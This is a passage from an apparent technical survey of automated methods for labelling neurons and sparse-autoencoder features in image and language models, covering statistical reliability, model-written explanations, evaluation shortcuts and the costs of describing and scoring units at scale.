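They also give a guarantee that the set contains the right label, on two conditions. The right label must be on the list, and its true score must beat every other label's by some minimum amount. If the right label were missing from a set that covers 95 runs, it could have won at most five. Even if it won each run with a probability of only 10%, it would win five or fewer of 100 independent runs only about 6% of the time. (The formula in the theorem and the last line of the published proof don't match, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong label change places, but this reasoning doesn't depend on either.)

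However, the runs aren't independent in the way the guarantee requires, because they all draw on the same probe images. If a rare concept happens to coincide with the neuron's activity in those images, it will tend to be the best match in most of the resampled datasets too. The method shows how much a label depends on which of the available images we use, but it can't show what label a new collection would produce.

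Yan and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 and two other image networks. The table gives the average share of runs that produced the most frequent label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
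| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

In ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes chose words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept. That can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect in ConvNeXt-Base.

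If a neuron's concept isn't on the list, the first condition is violated, but the method still produces a set of labels. A large set of unrelated labels is a useful warning, but a small set is weaker evidence that the label is right, because the method might choose a default label such as "black OR blue OR grey" in nearly every run. Near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" can violate the second condition, though a set that contains both does little harm.

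### Comparison with an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared patterns in its activations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05 because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number.

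A correction like the one in the bound should remove those results, but it wouldn't remove real effects that also occur in untrained networks. For example, a classifier trained on the random model's activations predicted the sentiment better than chance, probably because even random weights preserve some information about the words. Similarly, a neuron with random weights may respond more to dark images than to bright ones, so "black" could be a statistically sound label even though the neuron learned nothing.

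*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, false discoveries become more likely as the set of possible explanations grows larger and more complex. This is compatible with the slow growth of the margin in the bound. The bound limits how far each score is from its true value, but thousands of the 12 billion formulas may have almost the same true score.

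The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. La Rosa and colleagues did this when they discovered the default labels. For compound descriptions, the analysis of the untrained network should use the same images, concept list and maximum formula length. An IoU of 0.10 for a ten-concept formula is impressive only if formulas of that length score well below 0.10 on untrained neurons.

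## Descriptions written by models

A search over formulas can only combine concepts already on the list, but a language model can write a label without one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a language model to label all 307,200 neurons of the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL. Most later work builds on their procedure.

### Explain, simulate, score

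The procedure has three steps, and GPT-4 does the first two:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives the five 64-token excerpts that activate the neuron most, with an activation for each token. The researchers rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and set negative values to 0. GPT-4 then writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts an activation for every token.
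3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations on ten excerpts. Five of these activate the neuron strongly, and five are random.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 0, 4 and 1, the score is 1, because correlation ignores overall scale.

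Bills and colleagues at OpenAI also proposed ablation scoring, a stricter test that replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones. Oikarinen and Weng later used this test for their weighted sums. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

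*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was only 0.15 and that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI's announcement of the study reported just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives as 0.33% of the total. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700. By either count, fewer than 1% of neurons got a label that predicted their activations well.

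The low scores are partly due to the explainer, since OpenAI found that people wrote better labels than GPT-4. The neurons are probably another cause. In one layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average. Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in that layer's activation space until GPT-4 could explain them better, and these directions averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions, because the researchers optimised them for the score.

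### A strict test of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether these fitted the label. A perfect label would fit every input on which the neuron's activation was above zero, and no others.

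On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the inputs that fitted its label, and only 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the label. (As the bulldog example uses the terms, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

Any activation above zero counted as active, so weak activations may explain some of the activating inputs that didn't fit the label. They can't explain why neurons were silent on so many inputs that did fit, because a higher threshold would only increase that number. The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels were therefore informative, but much less so than a score of 0.8 suggests.

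Huang and colleagues also tried to detect each label's concept from several neurons at once. A simple classifier had an F1 score of 0.73 using 16 neurons with similar labels and 0.69 using 16 random neurons, so at that number the labels hardly helped to find the right neurons.

A second test checked whether the model used the labelled neurons. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers gave some of its neurons the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27% of all labels. They ranked neurons by how well the relevant label scored, replaced the values of a growing share of them, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

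Choosing neurons by their labels worked no better than choosing them at random, except for numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences worked far better, so some neurons do matter, but the labels mostly fail to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. That result is evidence against using single neurons to explain a model as much as it is evidence against the labels.

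### How a wrong label gets a high score

While working on the OpenAI study, Leo Gao found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. The research group EleutherAI uses a similar example, a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "stop" can predict high activations on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation with the feature's actual activations.

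Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and each of the five top excerpts contains "don't stop" once. If "stop" does not appear in the five random excerpts, a simulator given the label "stop" marks exactly the right five tokens and scores 1. If one excerpt in 100 contains "stop" without "don't", there is about a 5% chance that any of the random excerpts will be one of these. If one is, the simulator marks six of the 640 tokens, five of them correctly, and still scores 0.91. Yet if only one "stop" in ten follows "don't", the neuron does not respond to nine-tenths of the inputs that fit its label.

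Vague wording makes model-written labels hard to refute. More than 30% of the labels for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

Top examples can also make labels too narrow. EleutherAI found that labels based only on the strongest activations of SAE features missed much of what the features did at lower levels, and that examples from the whole range worked better. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had found that adding weaker activations lowered the score. The results probably differ because EleutherAI tested labels at all levels of activation, while half of OpenAI's test excerpts were chosen from those with the strongest activations.

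An explainer given only a neuron's top examples lacks the weakly activating inputs that would reveal when a label is too narrow. It also lacks inputs that resemble the top examples but leave the neuron inactive, which would reveal when a label is too broad. Random text rarely includes these similar but inactive inputs.

### Captions and contrasting images

Captioning models can write the labels for neurons in image networks. MILAN (2022) describes the image regions that activate a neuron and, like CLIP-Dissect, penalises descriptions that would fit almost any picture, such as "object". Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, also captions the images that activate a neuron most. Its labels are clearly better than those of competing methods, but a label can look right for these top images and still be too broad.

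*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026) pairs each top image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then describes what the top images show and the similar ones don't. In a test with 200 SAE features and three labels for each, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only activating images. For all but one of the explainer models tested, the labels also predicted the features' activations better, by up to 18%.

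The method also uses contrast to choose among candidate labels. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, and many of its top images show a cat in a carton. A simplified embedding of such an image might have 0.6 in the direction of "carton" and 0.8 in the direction of "cat", so "cat" would win. The contrasting image shows only a cat, so its embedding is 0 and 1. The method subtracts a fraction γ of the part that the two have in common:

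adjusted = positive − γ × (positive · contrasting) × contrasting

With γ = 0.5, the adjusted values are 0.6 for "carton" and 0.4 for "cat", and "carton" wins.

The researchers started with a long list of ImageNet class names and added labels written by a vision-language model. They tested labels by generating images from them and measuring the neuron's average activation on those images, as a share of its maximum on real images. The table shows the results for 200 neurons in ResNet-50, with standard errors of about two percentage points.

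| Method that selects the label | Class names only | With labels written from activating images | With labels written from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 32.4% | 34.1% |
| Contrastive projection | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Across all the networks and selection methods, model-written labels raised this measure by 8% in relative terms when the model was given only activating images, and by 10% when given both sets. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model write labels at all. The contrastive choice among labels added 6% over CLIP-Dissect and 14% over SemanticLens.

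Subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction (γ = 1) suppressed everything about animals and produced the label "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

The problem was worse with images of skin lesions, where the activating and contrasting sets had an average similarity of 0.96. For two embeddings that similar, full subtraction leaves only 28% of the original length. The weaker subtraction did best there, with a correlation of 0.25 between predicted and real activations, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. With 64 features and standard errors of about 0.02, that difference could be chance.

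### Explainers that run experiments

MAIA, an agent from 2024, can create contrasting images instead of relying on those already in a collection. It gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, tools for finding the images that activate a neuron most, generating new ones and editing them. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, the agent can remove the grass and see whether the activation changes.

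Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's on artificial neurons with known concepts, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people with the same tools. For real neurons, a test compared activations on images generated from the labels of MAIA, MILAN and people. Each label contributed 14 image prompts, and a language model picked the most and least fitting prompts for each label from all 42. This can show which label fits best, but it is unlikely to reveal that a neuron also responds to something none of the three mentions.

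*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text. Its agent starts with the ten excerpts that activate an SAE feature most and writes several possible labels. For each label, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the label is correct, runs the model on it, and accepts, rejects or revises the label according to the result.

For one feature, the ordinary procedure gave the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which keep parts of a program from interfering with each other. The agent tested "He turned the lock on the door" and ruled out physical locks.

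Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the labelling procedure of Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of neurons and SAE features. They used GPT-5 for both methods and tested ten features per layer, in four layers of each of three language models. The averages over the twelve layers are as follows.

| Measure | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences written from the label that activated the feature strongly | 0.30 | 0.59 |
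| Correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The larger gain is on a test that resembles SAGE's own procedure, which writes sentences from a label and keeps the label if they activate the feature. The test also doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. If a feature responded to all negative contractions but its label mentioned only "can't", every sentence written from the label would still activate the feature. The smaller gain in correlation is probably the better guide to how much the labels improved.

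### Several descriptions for one neuron

An explainer that must give a single label to a neuron that responds to dogs and cars will either leave one out or look for a vague label that covers both. SAGE can accept several labels for the same feature. PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) also gives a neuron several descriptions, and *NeuronScope* (2026) does so with a group of cooperating agents.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists PRISM among the methods that rate both how polysemantic a neuron is and how well its descriptions fit. Such ratings have the same weakness as long OR formulas, so each description needs its own test on new inputs.

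### The explainer's hidden list

An explainer that isn't given a list of concepts still has a candidate set, which is the labels it is likely to write. In the skin-lesion experiment, the vision-language models used for ordinary photographs tended to produce generic labels instead of medical terms, so GPT-5.2 replaced them for the same features and images. As in the "shop window" problem, concepts can be missing from the candidate set, but here there is no list to check for them.

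The hidden list also changes with the model and the prompt. Han and colleagues note that different language models often explain the same feature differently, and Feldhus and Kopf say the same of different prompts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline. *SAGE* and *SAEExplainer* (2026) both introduce new methods and criticise existing ones for over-generalising, so the fault that Gao noticed in 2023 has persisted through several generations of explainers.

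The score may not reveal an error that the explainer and the simulator share. Oikarinen and Weng therefore recommend using different models for the two jobs. This is only a partial remedy, since two models trained on similar text may make the same error about a word's meaning. Bills and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels, and they preferred the ones that scored well.

Model-written labels have one statistical advantage. The margin of error in a search depends on the number of candidates, but a label that the model finishes before anyone collects the test inputs counts as a single candidate, however many labels the model could have written. An agent that revises its label after each experiment loses this advantage for those experiments, so its final label needs a fresh set of test inputs.

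### When the explainer finds nothing

In the standard procedure, the explainer must describe every neuron, including inactive and unselective ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) produced labels for 16,299 of 16,384 features. The other 85 had too few examples for the procedure, so the explainer labelled every feature it received. SAGE can reject individual labels, but its instructions still call for a final conclusion after three rounds of review.

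Explainer models sometimes give no concept for a neuron, even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Neuronpedia lists this explanation from GPT-4-turbo for a neuron in GPT-2 Small: "There is no specific pattern or word that causes activation in Neuron 4". The site stores this sentence in the same place as any other label, so anyone counting labelled neurons would include this neuron unless they read the text.

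Some protocols explicitly allow for units that have no clear interpretation. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) prompts the explainer to note when there is no single clear explanation, and to grade each unit from specific to polysemantic. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the category "Uncategorized" for features without a well-supported interpretation. GPT-4o suggested categories, and two experts then chose independently. The experts agreed on 84% of the features, but both had seen GPT-4o's suggestions, which could have led them to the same mistakes.

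Researchers can also discard labels with low scores and leave those neurons unexplained. With FALCON, an earlier contrastive method for image networks, only about 20% of neurons met the criteria for being explainable. But a low score doesn't show that a neuron has no concept. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain.

To test whether an explainer abstains correctly, researchers need units for which they know the answer. Some tests already use such units. SASC, a method that summarises the phrases a unit responds to, recovered the correct description for 88% of a set of artificial text units, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the available text. But all of those units had a concept, so the test couldn't detect whether an explainer invents concepts for units without one. Adding units with shuffled activations would fix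 this, because any specific label for them would be wrong.

An explainer can err by abstaining on a neuron that has a clear concept or by labeling one that doesn't, and both errors matter. Suppose 300 of 1,000 neurons have a clear concept, and an explainer abstains on 20% of these and on 80% of the other 700. It labels 380 neurons, and 140 of them, or 37%, have no clear concept. Checking only its abstentions would miss this problem, because 560 of the 620 are correct.

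An explainer that abstains can also be right that the inputs show no interesting pattern, yet miss the neuron's effect on the output. EleutherAI describes a feature that activated on function words and punctuation, in which Llama, the explainer, found no interesting pattern. When the researchers also showed Llama the words that the feature makes more likely, which were "she", "her" and similar words, it revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

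## The cost of describing every neuron

Most of the labelling studies so far covered no more than a few thousand neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200, and OpenAI has trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. At that scale, cost limits which methods researchers can use and how thoroughly they can check the results.

### Searching through formulas

Three operators can combine Broden's 1,198 concepts into about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, counting different orders separately. La Rosa and Gilpin ran Mu and Andreas's beam search with a width of five. For each neuron, the search extended 15 formulas with every operator and nearly every other concept, so it scored 53,775 formulas, about 45 times the number of concepts. This took 5,929 seconds per neuron.

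At that speed, scoring all 15 billion formulas would take about 54 years per neuron. (La Rosa and Gilpin give a figure of 400 million hours. They seem to have multiplied their assumed 0.005 seconds per formula by the number of pixel comparisons instead of the number of formulas, which would give about 21,000 hours.)

Plain beam search is slow because it compares every formula with the neuron's activations pixel by pixel. An upper limit on the IoU often makes this unnecessary. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 places. Concept A covers 30 of them and 50 others, for an IoU of 30 ÷ 150 = 0.20. Concept B covers 10 of them and 200 others. "A OR B" covers at most 40 of the active places and at least 200 others, so its IoU is at most 40 ÷ 300 = 0.13. This is lower than the IoU of A alone, so the search can discard the formula without comparing any pixels.

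La Rosa and colleagues introduced a heuristic of this kind in their study of activation ranges. That heuristic also uses the location of each concept, so it has to keep the annotations in memory during the search. La Rosa and Gilpin's newer heuristic uses only counts, as in the example. Neither heuristic sets the limit too low, so both return the same formula as plain beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm searches all the formulas by keeping a queue of unfinished ones and estimating upper and lower limits on the IoU that each could reach if extended. It repeatedly extends the most promising formula and discards any whose upper limit is below the best lower limit so far. When the queue is empty, no formula of the allowed length can beat the best one found.

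The table gives the average number of seconds per neuron for 50 neurons of ResNet18, on one workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 3090.

| Search | 25 concepts, no overlaps | 847 concepts, no overlaps | 1,198 concepts, frequent overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |
| Beam search with the location heuristic | 10.4 | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search with the count heuristic | 0.2 | 12 | 123 |
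| Optimal algorithm | 0.1 | 91 | 5,768 |

Overlaps slow down the optimal algorithm because counts alone don't show how many places two concepts share. In the last setting, it estimated limits on the IoU of about 128 million formulas per neuron and computed the exact IoU of only 47. The optimal algorithm would take 34 days for a layer of 512 neurons, compared with about 15 hours for beam search with the location heuristic. The count heuristic is better for long formulas. In the setting with 847 concepts, raising the maximum length from 3 to 20 concepts increased the count heuristic's time from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes per neuron, while the location heuristic's time rose from 0.62 to 26.6 minutes.

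The optimal algorithm improves the labels very little. With overlapping concepts, it found a different formula from beam search for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. For those neurons, the average IoU rose by only 0.002 to 0.004.

Some of the new formulas have the same IoU but a more accurate meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image showed a ball pit in a dining room, so the data couldn't support excluding that combination. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", excludes only flowers in dining rooms, which some images did show.

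The optimal algorithm is slowest for neurons that match nothing well, because many formulas then have similar limits. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore suggest running beam search first and using the optimal algorithm only on neurons that seem interpretable.

### What a model-written description costs

When a language model writes and scores the descriptions, the cost is roughly:

cost = units × (explainer tokens + scored examples × scorer tokens per example) × price per token

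Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give enough detail to fill in this formula. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per SAE feature, or 1,280 tokens plus instructions. One of their scoring methods, called fuzzing, used about 198 tokens for each of 100 examples. Their estimates imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens, so one feature costs about:

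(1,280 + 100 × 198) × $0.34 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0072

Describing and scoring the neurons of GPT-2 XL costs about $2,200, and doing the same for 16 million features costs about $115,000. Writing the descriptions accounts for only 6% of the cost, so a cheaper explainer saves little unless scoring also becomes cheaper.

Published totals are hard to compare because they may or may not include scoring. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Fuzzing every feature on 100 examples would cost about $10,000 at the rates above, so the $1,300 must include much less scoring. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of the descriptions alone at $200 per million features, but 1,280 million tokens would cost about $435 at the price they give.

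The formula also leaves out the cost of recording activations. Paulo and colleagues ran the models on 10 million tokens, in passages of 256. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, 15% on average never activated, but this fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens. Saving money on this step can therefore make working units look inactive.

Paying for a stronger explainer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't raise description scores much above Llama's. Both models' descriptions scored about as well as ones written by a person. Asking Llama to reason step by step took more computation but didn't significantly improve its scores.

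### Cheaper scoring

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced several methods that need less. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the scorer classifies marked tokens in an excerpt as fitting the description or not. Embedding scoring uses a small model's embeddings to check whether excerpts that activate the unit are closer to the description than other excerpts are.

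The table gives the estimated cost with 100 excerpts per unit, using Llama 70b for all methods except embedding scoring. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Method | Cost for 100,000 units | Cost for 16 million units | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 | $8,000 | 0.32 |
| Detection | $588 | $94,000 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $108,000 | 0.69 |
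| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $576,000 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing costs less than a fifth as much as simulation, and its scores seem to match human judgments at least as well, although the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could be chance with only 81 descriptions. Simulating all tokens at once also requires access to the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of leading closed models don't offer. Predicting one token at a time avoids this but costs about five times as much.

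Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right tokens but not their context, such as "stop" for a unit that responds only to "don't stop". Detection is more likely to give such a description a low score, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives more recent prices. It uses Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. With 100 excerpts per unit, detection costs $58 for 100,000 units and simulation costs $931. For 16 million units, detection would cost about $9,300 and simulation about $149,000. Simulation saves less because Jev treats every token as a separate question and needs the instructions repeated each time, so scoring one token takes about 69 input tokens. The Llama estimates date from 2024, so these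 figures don't show which model is cheaper today.

### Scores that don't depend on the description

Inexpensive scoring is useful only if it measures the quality of the description. Chen found that a rule that didn't use the description could do well on many fuzzing tests. In the examples that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small, the token with the strongest activation is usually in the middle of the excerpt, so the rule was to answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating examples) was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the description.

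Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. When he assumed the marks in non-activating examples were at random positions, the rule still scored 88.0%. But the language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake on the few examples the rule got wrong.

OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL have a similar problem, because the five most activating excerpts come first in each file. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the neurons' descriptions had an average correlation of 0.160.

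Both problems are good reasons to run a control in which some units get another unit's description. On excerpts cut at random positions, Jev's simulations of 49 features had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the correct descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with only 8 billion parameters also passed this test, with 0.194 for correct descriptions and 0.019 for shuffled ones. For 1,000 units, adding a fuzzing test with shuffled descriptions would cost about $7 at the 2024 Llama price.

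### Small explainers and n-grams

A small model trained for the task can replace a large general explainer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters and used it to describe all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the explainer read 1,280 tokens per neuron, describing them all would cost about $200 even at the 2024 price of the much larger Llama 70b, not counting training.

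Choi and colleagues report that the descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. That is impressive for such a small model, but Chen's results show that automated metrics can reward the wrong things, so the descriptions may still be less accurate than the expert's.

N-gram descriptions don't need a large language model at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. It describes a unit by short sequences of tokens, some of which can be wildcards that match any token. The method works as follows:

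1. Take up to 16 excerpts that activate the unit.
2. Shorten each from the beginning to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation.
3. Replace each remaining token with a neutral one. If the unit still activates, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Add a neutral token at the beginning to test whether the unit depends on the position in the text.

For the unit that responds to "don't stop", the result should be "don't stop" rather than just "stop". Searching large amounts of text for these sequences takes little computation, so it is practical to check how often a sequence appears without activating the unit. Gao and colleagues considered this check extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator.

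The n-gram descriptions vary widely in accuracy. One feature was active in 97% of the places its n-grams predicted, and they predicted 56% of its activations. For another feature, the figures were 6% and 5%. Gao and colleagues say the method captures only very simple patterns, so it would probably fail for a neuron that responds to a topic such as music, which can appear in many phrases.

### Models that explain their own activations

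Some explainers work from a model's internal activations instead of from excerpts. Paulo and colleagues mention a version that needs no training, in which researchers ask a model what a placeholder word means and insert the feature into the model's activations at that word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains an explainer to answer questions such as which inputs activate a given direction. If a direction activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".

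Once the explainer is trained, it needs only a short question to produce each description. At 50 tokens per question, 16 million descriptions would take 0.8 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion if the explainer reads 40 excerpts for each unit. But the descriptions still need scoring, which made up 94% of the cost in the calculation for Paulo and colleagues' method. Training also requires examples of good descriptions, and an explainer trained on another model's descriptions may learn that model's mistakes.

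*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind conclude that models explain their own internals better than other models can. It argues that this isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, because a model already computes with its own activations, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. Whatever the reason, the advantage would make a model a sensible choice as its own explainer, though its descriptions could still be inaccurate.

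*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a model to report the activation of a particular neuron at a particular token. These reports don't save money, since running the model already gives the exact value. But comparing a report with that value makes it easy to find mistakes, which is rarely as easy with descriptions in words.

### Paying people to check

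Human ratings cost much more than automated scores. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of its concept across the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, one rating of one image cost $0.004. With three raters per image, checking one description would have cost $600. They had 1,000 descriptions to check, because they compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks.

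The researchers used importance sampling to choose which images to rate, because a small random sample would usually miss a rare concept. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 has only about a 9% chance of including any of those 50. Importance sampling selects informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. For each image, the researchers measured how far the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present were from their respective averages. The larger the product of these two differences, the more likely they were to select the image.

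They weighted each image to correct for the uneven selection, so an image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counted one-fiftieth as much. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a test with clear concepts such as "lizard". If a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters say they see it, the chance that they are right is only 31%. If SigLIP already gives a 50% chance that the concept is present, that chance rises to 98%. Combining the ratings with SigLIP's estimates cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

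With 90 images and two raters, checking one description cost $0.72, and the whole study cost $720. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy without these improvements would have cost $108,000. They expected the measured correlations to be off by about 12% on average, or 16% if they hadn't used SigLIP's estimates to interpret the ratings.

The table gives the average correlations for single-concept descriptions. Each cell first shows the result without SigLIP's estimates, then the result with them.

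| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| INVERT (the method of Bykov and colleagues) | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.09 |

Linear Explanations did best in every comparison, even though it could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. The researchers think this is because it fits a neuron's whole range of activations, while the language-model methods look mainly at the strongest ones. MAIA's results were the most disappointing for its price. Describing 100 neurons with MAIA cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer, so describing 307,200 neurons would cost roughly $200,000 to $360,000.

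This version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, which gives it an advantage when SigLIP helps judge them. Without SigLIP's estimates, the average lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.041 to 0.028. Some advantage may remain, because SigLIP also helped select the images and the five methods. The ranking covers late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features.

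Even at $0.72 each, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $221,000. Checking a random 100 costs $72, which is enough to estimate a method's average quality but not to determine whether a particular neuron's label is right.

### Describing fewer neurons

Some questions require describing only a random sample of neurons. For example, a sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of neurons with a clear concept, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, however large the model is. But a sample easily misses rare types. If one neuron in 1,000 responds to a certain concept, a sample of 400 will contain no such neuron about two-thirds of the time.

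Researchers can also filter out unpromising units before the expensive steps. If they described 16 million features, scored the descriptions with embeddings and used fuzzing only for the higher-scoring half, they would spend about $69,000 instead of $115,000. But embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings, so the discarded half would contain many good descriptions. Filters based on activations and applied before any labelling, such as the ratio that Ji and colleagues use, can also exclude neurons with a clear concept.

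Any filter based on inputs may also discard units that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description of its inputs. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for descriptions of their effects, so a feature's effects would be worth testing before discarding it.

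Another option is to write descriptions only when someone asks for them. On Neuronpedia, users can request a new description for a feature in addition to any the site already stores. The cost then depends on how many units people look at, and newer explainers can replace old descriptions over time. But nobody can search by meaning for a unit that has no description. Choi and colleagues' database allows such searches across every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is a good reason to describe a whole model when the explainer is cheap to run.

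Researchers who study one behaviour can limit their descriptions to the neurons that affect it. They can fix each neuron at its average activation, measure how much the model's answer changes and describe the 100 neurons with the largest effects. Even with an agent as expensive as MAIA, the descriptions would cost only about $100. However, finding those neurons by testing 307,200 one at a time on 100 inputs takes about 31 million runs of the model.

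This approach can miss neurons that have the same function as each other, as well as neurons that affect the behaviour only on inputs the researchers didn't try. The approach is also poorly suited to discovering behaviour nobody suspected, because researchers must choose the behaviour in advance.

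## Whether other units carry clearer concepts

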